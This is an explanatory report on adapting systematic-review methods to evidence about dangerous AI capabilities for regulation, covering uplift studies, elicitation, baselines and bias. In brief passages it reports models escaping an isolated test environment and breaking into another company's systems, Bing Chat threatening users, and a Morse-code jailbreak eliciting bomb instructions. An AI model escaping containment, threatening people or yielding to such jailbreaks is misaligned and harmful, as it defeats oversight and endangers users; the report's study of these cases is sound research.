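# Reviewing and Aggregating Evidence on Dangerous AI Capabilities for Regulation

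## Systematic reviews and the evidence on dangerous AI capabilities

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence sometimes have to decide whether a model or class of models can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network or coaching a novice through making a weapon. No single test settles this, so regulators work from test results, experiments, company reports and academic papers that different people produced for different purposes. They often have to decide before the evidence is strong, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". In a systematic review, reviewers answer a question from scattered studies by following rules they set in advance for finding studies, choosing among them, judging their quality and combining their results. Medicine has relied on this method for more than thirty years.

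Experiments have produced mixed results on whether chatbots help people plan or carry out dangerous biological work. The American research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three). The models dated from summer 2023. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recount that experiment and report a larger one of their own at Amazon, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) plans. They confirmed a material effect only for the radiological plans. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*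 describes non-experts who did far better at writing a virology laboratory protocol with AI than with the internet alone.

These findings do not necessarily contradict each other, because the models differ and writing one protocol is a smaller task than planning an attack. But a regulator needs to know whether the difference in results comes from the models, the tasks or faults in the studies, and cannot learn this by comparing the three summaries.

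### Four basic terms

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do, or help a person do, that could contribute to severe harm. One example is finding unknown flaws in widely used software. Like many dangerous capabilities, this skill also has legitimate uses, since defenders want it too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists others, including chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation and the ability to do AI research. It distinguishes capability from propensity, which is a model's tendency to use what it can do.

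A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions. The UK institute, a government body founded in 2023, sets models hacking tasks graded from novice to expert. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level tasks on average. The figure had risen to half by the trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025.

Test conditions matter because results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. One common technique is scaffolding, software around the model that lets it use tools or split a job into steps. On a public set of software-engineering problems, the UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised average success by almost 40% over the best model with only a basic scaffold. A low score can therefore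 result from a weak model or from too little elicitation. Some developers promise to match their elicitation to the resources of the attackers they have in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one such promise and criticizes the developer for leaving those resources vague.

An uplift study, such as the institute's virology experiment, compares people who have AI help with people who do not. In that experiment, the non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean that they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. Suppose that 20 people in 100 succeed with the internet alone, which gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or 54 people in 100, and the two ends of the interval correspond to about 41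 and 66.

### Who produces the evidence

Developers test their own models and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. They also publish safety frameworks, which set out the test results that would trigger extra precautions. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that issued or updated one in 2025. Occasionally a developer publishes a full study, as Amazon did.

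Government institutes test models from many developers. The British institute has examined more than 30 systems since November 2023. It publishes trends rather than assessments of named models, and it withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It also says its report is not a comprehensive review of the literature. Such institutes give regulators informed testing, but outsiders cannot check it in detail.

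Independent evaluators include RAND, Apollo Research and the non-profit METR. METR is best known for estimating the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Apollo Research has drawn attention to models that fail when testers simply ask them a question but succeed with better tools.

Academics publish the most papers, but few are relevant to severe harm. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Academics also build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in public benchmarks into categories relevant to the EU's AI Act. Of thirteen capabilities, three, including self-replication and AI research, had no questions, and seven more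 had very few. Autonomy had five questions, and CBRN capabilities had 17.

### How a systematic review differs from a narrative one

In a narrative review, an author chooses and weighs sources by judgment, without fixed rules. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), a chapter in the handbook of the health research network Cochrane, names bias as the main problem with ad hoc selection. An author who already thinks that models are dangerous will tend to remember the British figure of 4.7, while a sceptic will tend to remember RAND's null result. This can happen even to a skilled and honest author, and readers cannot see what the author left out.

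Systematic reviewers still use judgment, but they commit to a question and methods before examining the results, record each decision, and try to collect every study that fits their criteria. These practices make systematic reviews useful to regulators. Lasserson and colleagues note that reviews already inform drug licensing and insurance coverage decisions, where the review process must be auditable and withstand legal scrutiny.

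The method grew out of a complaint by the British physician Archie Cochrane, who in 1979 reproached the medical profession for having no organised, regularly updated summary of its randomised trials. Iain Chalmers and others responded by publishing a database of trials and a collection of reviews on pregnancy and childbirth. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same handbook, Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) describe how this work led to the UK Cochrane Centre in 1992 and the international Cochrane Collaboration in 1993. Reviewers have since applied the method to other fields, including environmental exposure.

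### The stages in order

A review begins with a question, and for the effect of an intervention, reviewers usually specify a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. "Is this model dangerous?" leaves out all four, so reviewers need a more precise question, such as "Do people with one university course in biology write more workable protocols with a chatbot than with a search engine?" Without that precision, reviewers tend to answer whatever question the available studies happen to address.

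The reviewers next write a protocol, a plan that they settle before they examine the evidence. This stops them from choosing rules to suit the results, for instance by excluding a type of study after seeing that its findings are inconvenient. Reviewers sometimes need to change the plan, and *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a set of guidelines for reviews that use AI tools, asks them to date and justify every amendment.

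The search should find as many eligible studies as possible, including unpublished ones. Researchers and companies may decide whether to publish a study based on its results, so searching only journals can bias the review. At least two people then apply the eligibility criteria independently, so that one person's mistake or preference does not decide which studies are included. Cochrane will not publish a review that one person proposes to do alone.

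Appraisal means judging each study's risk of bias, the chance that its design or conduct pushes its result away from the truth. A review without appraisal treats careless and careful studies as equally credible. One source of bias is grading. If the experts who grade attack plans know which plans were written with AI help, they may grade those plans higher or lower because of it. Gupta and colleagues therefore hid from their graders which group each plan came from.

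In the synthesis, reviewers combine the results. If the studies measured similar things, reviewers can use meta-analysis, a statistical technique that produces one summary estimate. If the studies measured different things, reviewers set out the findings in a structured way without averaging them. Either method is better than counting studies for and against, because two small experiments can each fall short of statistical significance and still show a clear effect when pooled.

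A combined result can still be a poor guide, so reviewers then rate the certainty of the evidence, usually with GRADE, which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* that randomised trials normally start at high and other studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, imprecision, signs of unpublished results, and indirectness, which is the gap between what a study measured and what the decision depends on. Their example is a review of compression stockings on long flights. In nine trials with 2,637 passengers, stockings cut symptomless blood clots by about 90%, and the certainty was high. In six trials in the same review, stockings reduced leg swelling by 4.7 points, with an interval from 4.5 to 4.9.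 Despite the narrow interval, the certainty was low, because nobody had validated the measure of swelling or hidden from the assessors who wore stockings.

The last step in a systematic review is writing the report. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard checklist, whose 27 items include the full search strategies, the reasons for excluding studies that looked eligible, and the reviewers' competing interests. According to *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, the report should let users judge whether to trust the review and let other researchers replicate or update it.

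### Where AI evidence strains the method

The most basic difficulty is that AI studies measure different things. Gupta and colleagues note that CBRN studies differ in who counts as a non-expert, which threats are in scope, what the comparison group may use, how graders score, and what result counts as a finding. Even the meaning of "uplift" varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, the British institute uses it for assistance with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means improvement from one model version to the next.

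Researchers also disagree about what an uplift study is for. Those guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the customary 0.05, and also ask for effect sizes with intervals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot where volunteers without AI mostly completed the protocol, argues for recording success at many points in the protocol instead of testing for uplift as a single yes-or-no outcome. Results from tests without human participants are just as hard to compare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the measured rate of harmful output depends on the elicitation, scoring rule, threat model and sampling as well as the model, so testers can change the rate without changing the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of AI evaluation research up to June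 2026, followed the PRISMA reporting rules but did not pool its results because the benchmarks and threat models were too different.

There are also few peer-reviewed studies of dangerous capabilities. Medical reviewers can start from CENTRAL, Cochrane's register of trial reports, but reviewers of AI evidence have to gather much of their material from grey literature (system cards, institutes' own reports and preprints). Results that haven't been peer reviewed may still be correct, but no editor has insisted on the missing details. Gupta and colleagues cite an assessment of developers' model reports against a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, in which no report fully met the standard.

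Many of the results also come from parties with a stake in them. Cochrane encourages reviewers to consider which trials raise a notable concern about conflicts of interest. Applied to AI, that test would flag almost every system card, so it would do little to distinguish between them. What developers withhold may matter more than any bias in what they publish. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers know how their models performed on internal tests but don't publish much of that information. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than any available to the public. Disclosure has been getting worse on at least one measure. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 over its two latest releases, according to the 2026 AI Index, as cited by Gringras and Salahshoor.

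Developers replace their models within months. Cumpston and colleagues estimate that a full systematic review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol. The British institute estimated, from data up to mid-2025, that the length of hacking task models can complete unaided doubles every eight months or less. At that pace, it would grow at least eightfold during a two-year review.

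AI studies often test models that are already behind the best ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor placed the models tested in 12,668 papers on a general capability scale and compared each with the best model publicly available when it was tested. The median paper lagged by 10.45 points, somewhat more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the lag was growing by about four points a year. The size of the lag is uncertain because most test dates are estimates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the scale, the median lag was only 3.52 points. The papers are also not mainly about dangerous capabilities. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text gave a test date, however, and without one a reviewer can hardly tell how old a reassuring result is. Reviewers can add new studies as they appear, which they call a living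 review, but this does not help with a paper that was already out of date when it was published.

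## Setting the question and selecting the evidence

Whether a model is dangerous depends in large part on conditions outside the model. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for tracking AI risk over time, defines risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by the harm it would do, then adds up the products. The total can change when someone gives the model more computing power or deploys it somewhere new. Reviewers therefore have to specify the computing power and deployment setting before they can tell which studies answer the question.

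### Adapting the question format

The four parts of a medical review question (population, intervention, comparison and outcome, or PICO) all have counterparts in AI.

The population in the review question is the actor, meaning the person or group who might do harm. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, a particular harm becomes feasible for an actor who has enough resources, such as money, expertise, materials and access. Actors start with some of these resources, and a model can add others. The same additions might make the harm feasible for a trained laboratory team but leave a novice far short, so a regulator can learn little about the team from a study of novices.

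In the review question, the model takes the place of the intervention, and a product name is too vague to identify it. Reviewers need to know the exact version, the tools that testers connected to it, and the state of its safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that leading companies rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards, and they argue that either result alone can mislead. A test with safeguards on shows roughly what an ordinary user can get, but it is a poor guide to what someone could do after stealing the model and removing the safeguards.

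The comparison is with whatever other help the actor has. Researchers cannot run a real attack to see whether it succeeds, so the outcome is a step towards harm, and that step must be described precisely. CSIS gives the example of propaganda, which a model can write in bulk without supplying the audience that would make it influential.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) specifies each cyberattack scenario by actor, target and route. In one, attackers with a given level of resources break into a small company through its public-facing software and hold its data to ransom. The table turns that scenario into a review question.

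| Medical term | Counterpart in AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Actor, with existing skills and resources | Small criminal groups that can run hacking tools but not write them |
| Intervention | Model version, tools and safeguards | A named version with a command line and web access, safeguards removed |
| Comparison | Other help available to the actor | Search engines and public hacking tools, without an AI model |
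| Outcome | A step towards harm, with a measure | Share of groups that gain control of a test company's server within two days |

The format fits less well when a model acts without a malicious person behind it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In such cases the model is the actor, and reviewers should specify what instructions and access it had.

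Thomas, Kneale and colleagues (2024) write in *Determining the scope of the review and the questions it will address*, another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, that reviewers need not define all four parts with equal precision. A regulator worried about one product might specify the model precisely and accept any actor. Thomas and colleagues also warn that a question can be so specific that no study answers it. An empty review at least shows a regulator which test to commission, but a quick trial search would usually reveal the gap sooner.

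### Marginal risk

Reviewers can make the same test result look alarming or reassuring by changing what they compare it with. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk under some baseline, such as human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Absolute risk is the total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and analysts have little data to estimate their absolute probability.

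Baselines that include earlier AI models can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose that 20 attackers in 100 complete a step with the internet alone, and that each of six successive models raises the number by four. Each model adds only four percentage points over its predecessor, but the sixth adds 24 over the internet alone. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

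Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, and at least six of them referred to risk relative to competitors' models. There is a case for this, since one company's strict safeguards may protect few people if an equally capable model is available without them. But a company that relaxes its safeguards for this reason has to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from limited information. It also has to assume that risk does not grow with the number of users, which is doubtful for accidents such as bad medical advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marked Google DeepMind down for allowing this comparison. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that the comparison can be useful for a single release, but warns that as a general policy it could let overall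 AI risk grow exponentially.

For most regulatory reviews, the safest main comparison is with a world without modern AI, fixed at a stated date. Reviewers can add current models as a secondary comparison. They should also record the success rates in both groups, because a ratio alone doesn't show the absolute size of an increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of a 5% rise in deaths, which is far worse for heart attacks than for shark attacks.

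Someone still has to estimate the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates it from historical frequencies, case studies, incident reports and expert feedback. It notes that scenarios where humans lose control of an AI system have no such baseline, so a reviewer has to use absolute risk for them.

### One model or the frontier

A regulator deciding whether to restrict one release needs a different review from a legislature drafting rules for frontier models, the most capable of the day. Reviewers of a single model can work quickly, but they may find only the developer's own tests and perhaps one report from a government institute. Those reviewing frontier models as a group will find more studies, but the models, tools and dates will differ from study to study.

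A broad review can avoid a meaningless average by making narrower comparisons within it. Thomas and colleagues describe a review of all drugs that prevent blood clotting, in which reviewers compare specific drugs with one another. Similarly, a review of frontier AI models could include every model above a stated level of capability, then group the results by release period and by whether safeguards were on.

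Negative results also carry different weight in the two reviews. One sound demonstration that an available model can complete a step is enough to show that the frontier has reached it, whereas one model's failure proves nothing about other models and may not prove that even that model lacks the capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release.

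Thomas and colleagues also warn that reviewers can choose a narrow scope to produce the result they want. A review of only one model with its safeguards on would leave out much of the worrying evidence, even if the reviewers then followed every rule. The protocol should therefore justify the scope as well as state it.

### Sources and where to find them

Reviewers of dangerous capabilities draw on more kinds of sources than most medical reviewers do. The survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that developers gather through their own tests from information that comes from outside assessors and real use. Analysts then combine both to estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be. Ziosi and colleagues find weaknesses at each stage.

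System cards are the main public record of developers' own tests. They can show how a particular model version performed under the developer's conditions, even if outsiders never used that version. Academic databases generally do not index system cards, so reviewers should list every relevant model released in their period and look for each card on the developer's website. Reviewers should also save a dated copy of each card, since developers can revise it without notice. Ziosi and colleagues caution that capability tests alone cannot measure risk.

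Institute reports, available on the institutes' websites, add results from a second set of testers. Reviewers should note how much access those testers had. Ziosi and colleagues say that tests of a model's outputs alone tend to miss risks. They also describe early "external" audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication of negative results. Reviewers should therefore record who chose and paid the assessor rather than rely on the word "independent".

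Most of the experiments and new test methods appear in preprints, which often give more detail than a system card. Reviewers can search preprint servers by keyword, then follow citations forwards and backwards from the papers they find.

Benchmark results let reviewers compare many models on the same questions and see trends over time. Developers publish scores in system cards, and organisations such as Epoch AI collect them in public databases. Because scores depend on elicitation, two developers' scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

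Incident records show that a type of harm has happened at least once, and sometimes how. Reviewers can search the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attract publicity, and reviewers cannot use them to calculate how often a harm happens. They also contain no examples of harms that have never occurred, which is a serious gap when the question concerns rare catastrophes.

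Developers publish misuse reports on the security pages of their websites, describing how people have abused their services. Unlike laboratory tests, these reports can show what real attackers tried and which parts of the work they gave to the model. But developers can report only the misuse they detect, and they cannot see what people do with models run on their own computers.

Forecasts cover models that do not exist yet and events too rare to count. Reviewers can find forecasts in published surveys, on forecasting websites and inside risk models like the cybersecurity one above. A forecast is evidence of what informed people expected on a certain date, so reviewers should record that date and what the forecasters had read. Otherwise they may count one study twice, once directly and again through the forecasts it influenced.

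Expert interviews can uncover practical obstacles that nobody has written down, such as a laboratory technique that takes months to learn. Reviewers usually conduct the interviews themselves, so their protocol should specify how they will choose the experts and what they will ask. Ziosi and colleagues think expert judgment may be necessary where historical data are sparse, but that its limits in this field have not been explored enough. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a useful check, in which a cybersecurity expert was sent twelve probabilities to review, three of them falsified along with the reasons behind them. An expert who accepts the false figures without comment is probably not adding much information.

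### Rules for including studies

JBI, which publishes guidance for health reviewers, divides inclusion rules into those about the study (its participants, intervention, comparison, outcomes and design) and those about the publication (its date, language and type). The adapted question supplies most of the rules about the study, but the rules about the publication need more thought in AI than in medicine.

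The first difficulty is that every AI study has three relevant dates: when the developer released the model, when the researchers tested it, and when the report appeared. If reviewers select studies only by publication date, they will include new papers about old models. Reviewers interested in the current frontier should set their cut-off by the model's release date and decide in advance how to handle papers that omit the test date. They should also state when their search closed, so that readers know which models came too late to be included.

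Preprints should normally be eligible. In the handbook chapter *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped*, McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024) say that reviewers need a compelling argument to exclude studies because of their publication status. They acknowledge that the unpublished studies reviewers find may be unrepresentative, but consider excluding them all a bigger problem. Reviewers can give a weak preprint less weight later, when they appraise its quality.

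Reviewers can easily miss that two reports describe the same study. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) insist in *Collecting data* that the unit of a review is the study, not the report. The British institute's figure of 4.7 for its virology experiment appears in both its trends report and CSIS's guide, so reviewers who counted both documents would count one experiment twice. Conversely, one system card may describe dozens of separate tests. Li and colleagues suggest matching reports by details such as authors, sponsors, dates and number of participants. For AI tests, reviewers can also compare the model version, task set and tools. They should keep the secondary reports, which may contain details missing from the main one.

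A review protocol should not automatically exclude studies of models that developers have withdrawn. If a company withdrew a model because it performed alarmingly well on a dangerous task, excluding studies of it would remove the most relevant evidence. Those studies still show what a developer was able to build, and people may still be using copies of a model if its weights were downloadable. In a review of one current product, however, a study of its withdrawn predecessor is indirect evidence at best. Reviewers should include studies of withdrawn models in reviews of frontier capabilities, label them, and check whether anyone can still repeat the tests.

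Some studies will only partly meet the eligibility criteria, for example when researchers average the results of five models and only two are eligible. McKenzie and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which a review about children finds a study of people aged 12 to 18. The best solution is to obtain separate figures for the eligible group, and reviewers should state in the protocol what they will do if the researchers cannot supply them. McKenzie and colleagues also advise against excluding a study merely because it does not report the desired outcome, since the researchers may have measured that outcome and left it out, and the omission is useful information.

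### What two AI reviews caught and missed

Two large reviews show how much these rules matter. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) asked which risks AI safety research addresses and what remedies it proposes. They searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666 after removing duplicates. They added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, partly to catch important preprints, and kept 383 of the combined set.

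The largest group of those papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that cause a system to make mistakes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a much broader field than the debate about human extinction suggests. Their evidence supports the claim that peer-reviewed research covers many everyday problems, but it is weaker on the balance of the whole field because, as they acknowledge, their rules left out most preprints, company research and online forums. They also excluded papers whose contributions were specific to one application or that did not express a clear need for safe AI algorithms. Those rules suited their question, but they would probably exclude many experiments on whether chatbots help people carry out attacks. The search closed on 1 November 2023, so a regulator reading the paper in 2025 would have learned nothing about models released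 after that date.

For MIT's *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched more broadly for documents that classify the risks of AI. They registered a protocol in April 2024, searched Scopus and seven preprint servers, followed citations and asked experts for suggestions. Their search and initial consultation produced 17,288 records. Software that learned from their screening decisions ranked the records by likely relevance, and they stopped after screening 7,945. By the March 2026 version, they had included 74 documents and extracted 1,725 risks from them.

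Only 25 of the 74 documents were peer-reviewed journal articles. Another 26 were preprints, 15 were reports and eight were conference papers, so a rule admitting only journal articles would have excluded two-thirds of the collection. The database search found just 21 of the documents, citation searches found 13, and experts suggested the other 40. Reviewers of dangerous capabilities should expect something similar and set aside time to ask people in the field. Later suggestions were less likely to be relevant. Half of the first 44 documents that experts suggested after the original search met the criteria, compared with nine of the next 78.

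The repository also has gaps, because Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single category of risk. A detailed classification of biological threats, for example, would not qualify. They added this rule after registering the protocol, as well as a rule excluding documents about the sources of risk or the process of assessing it. They disclosed both changes and explained that they wanted to keep only the most relevant documents. McKenzie and colleagues permit such changes if the studies' findings did not prompt them.

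The repository also contains no estimates of likelihood or severity. A regulator can use it to choose questions and check for omissions, but an entry means only that someone has described a risk, not that any model can cause the harm.

### Selective publication and test registration

Even a perfect search will miss studies and outcomes withheld because of their results. The problem is common in medicine. Training slides from Cochrane (2021) cite research on studies that lacked a result for a review's main outcome. The researchers suspected selective withholding in 50% of those studies when the outcome was a benefit and 63% when it was a harm.

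A developer could mislead a regulator by publishing results selectively, even if every published number is true. Suppose a model really does help attackers, and any one experiment has a 60% chance of detecting the effect. If the developer runs three independent experiments, the chance that all three detect it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. In the other 78% of cases, at least one experiment finds nothing, and the developer could publish that one alone.

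Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has published only its favorable results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) gives the example of a social media company that announces a successful measure against hate speech. Independent researchers cannot know whether the measure was the company's first attempt or only the first that worked. Companies can also stay silent about failures that the public has already seen. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023 and that Microsoft never published a report on the incident. Reviewers should at least list the tests they would expect to see and note which are missing.

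Medicine's main remedy is registration. Before a trial begins, researchers enter it in a public register, stating what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Reviewers can then look for registered trials that never produced a report, compare the published outcomes with the planned ones, and use the registration number to link duplicate reports. According to Cochrane, registration could substantially reduce publication bias.

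A registration entry for an AI test would name the model or type of model, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. The scoring rule needs particular care because *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect. The study also describes registration in AI safety testing as virtually non-existent. Proposals exist, including PREP-Eval, a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites.

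A researcher can run many AI tests in an afternoon, pick the version with the best result and register it the next day. This is rarely possible with clinical trials, which take months or years. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the test before the model it will be run on is released. The study first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. Its final protocol, registered on 25 March 2026, included rules for which future models would qualify. The protocol was then applied to six models released later, and only the first was treated as the confirmatory test. The method could not have been tuned to that model's results, because the model was not available when the protocol was registered.

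This works well for outside researchers. A developer has early access to its unreleased models, so it would have to register much sooner, ideally before training, and outsiders would have to trust its account of the dates. Li and colleagues note that register entries often give little detail about design, can fall out of date, and cover only the researchers who comply. In medicine, many journals refuse to publish unregistered trials. Developers don't need a journal to publish a system card, so a regulator that wants a complete register would probably have to require registration.

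## Judging how far to trust each study

After choosing studies, reviewers must decide how far to trust each result. Medical reviewers look for specific faults in how researchers ran a trial and consider which way each fault would bias the result. Their checklist works for uplift studies with little change. But much AI evidence comes from tests of a model alone, which can go wrong in ways the medical checklist doesn't cover.

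### Risk of bias in medical trials

Cochrane introduced its tool for appraising randomised trials in 2008 and now recommends a revised version, *RoB 2*. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) lists five points where error can enter: the assignment of people to groups, departures from the planned treatment, missing results, the measurement of the outcome, and the choice of which result to report. For each point, reviewers answer short factual questions, such as whether the people measuring the outcome knew who had received the treatment. Fixed rules turn the answers into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which reviewers can override if they write down why.

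Reviewers judge one result at a time, because the same trial might measure deaths accurately but pain badly. The worst of the five judgements normally sets the overall rating, though several moderate concerns can together justify a rating of high risk of bias. Reviewers don't total a score, so careful randomisation cannot make up for a biased measurement.

Reviewers may also record the direction of the bias. For example, if patients switch to the other group's treatment, the groups become more alike and the measured effect shrinks. The same happens in an uplift study when people in the internet-only group secretly use a chatbot. Higgins and colleagues make this step optional and tell reviewers not to guess. The direction deserves more attention in studies of dangerous capabilities, because understating a capability may lead a regulator to allow a dangerous model, while overstating it may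 lead the regulator to restrict a harmless one.

Higgins and colleagues also say that reviewers should not add domains to the tool. Reviewers therefore need a separate checklist for tests of a model alone, though they can reuse the tool's factual questions, three levels and written reasons. The eight questions below would make a reasonable checklist.

### Does the task stand for the harm?

Testers give a model a substitute task instead of a real attack. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out that failure at the substitute is reassuring only if success at it is necessary for success at the real attack. If the model could cause the harm by a route the testers never considered, the test understates the danger. A substitute that is too easy overstates the danger, since a model that picks the right answer to a question about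 a laboratory technique may still be unable to guide anyone through it.

Researchers call this property construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well AI benchmarks achieve it. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 2,189. A language model then discarded most of the irrelevant ones, and 29 specialists checked the remaining 522 and analysed 445 of them.

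About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took their questions solely from readily available data, and another 27% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from exams that students sit without calculators. These questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how it handles harder ones. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

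These figures are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which probably include many tests of dangerous capabilities. Still, *EvalSafetyGap* summarises a separate review for the European Commission that found similar problems with validity, along with poor incentives and opportunities to game the tests.

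Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers study a model's wrong answers, and reviewers should check whether they did. About a fifth of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues examined required answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult for a model, and a model that loses marks for formatting looks less capable than it is.

### Was elicitation adequate?

Weak elicitation understates a model's capability, sometimes by a wide margin. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the security flaws in a benchmark of buffer overflows. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

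A model's success on a task is stronger evidence about its capability than a failure. A success sets a lower bound on what the model can do, which later failures don't change. When a model fails, the reason may be weak elicitation, and testers have no principled way to tell how close they came to its best performance. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that such tests cannot set an upper bound on capability.

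*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is less strict and allows that a poor score on a very easy test can "rule out" a capability. In its hypothetical example, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test that is much easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores lower probably cannot give expert help in a laboratory.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a failed test is always some evidence that a model lacks a capability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a capable model would have been to pass. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% probability that the model has the capability. If the test would have revealed it 90% of the time, a failure lowers that probability to about 9%. If weak elicitation meant the test would have revealed it only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 41%. Neither figure is zero, so Barnett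 and Thiergart are right that a failure sets no strict upper bound on capability, but a regulator might be justified in making quite different decisions at 9% and at 41%.

To assess the risk of misuse, testers need only draw out more of a model's dangerous abilities than an attacker could. They may have an advantage, such as access to a version without safety training or the ability to train the model further on the dangerous task. They lose much of this advantage if the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or someone steals them. When the risk is a model acting on its own, testers have no human attacker to outdo, and the model might use abilities that no tester found.

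Reviewers should check how many attempts, which tools and how much computing the testers allowed, and whether scores were still rising when they stopped. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects elicitation to be at least state-of-the-art and to match the abilities of potential attackers. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) credited Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming.

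### Had the model seen the test?

Models tend to score higher on a benchmark when its questions have leaked into their training data. This contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith, because they train models on vast amounts of internet text, which may include a public benchmark and its answers. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models scored significantly lower on similar new problems written by other researchers, probably because the originals were in their training data. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without any leak, by keeping whichever techniques happen to raise scores on it.

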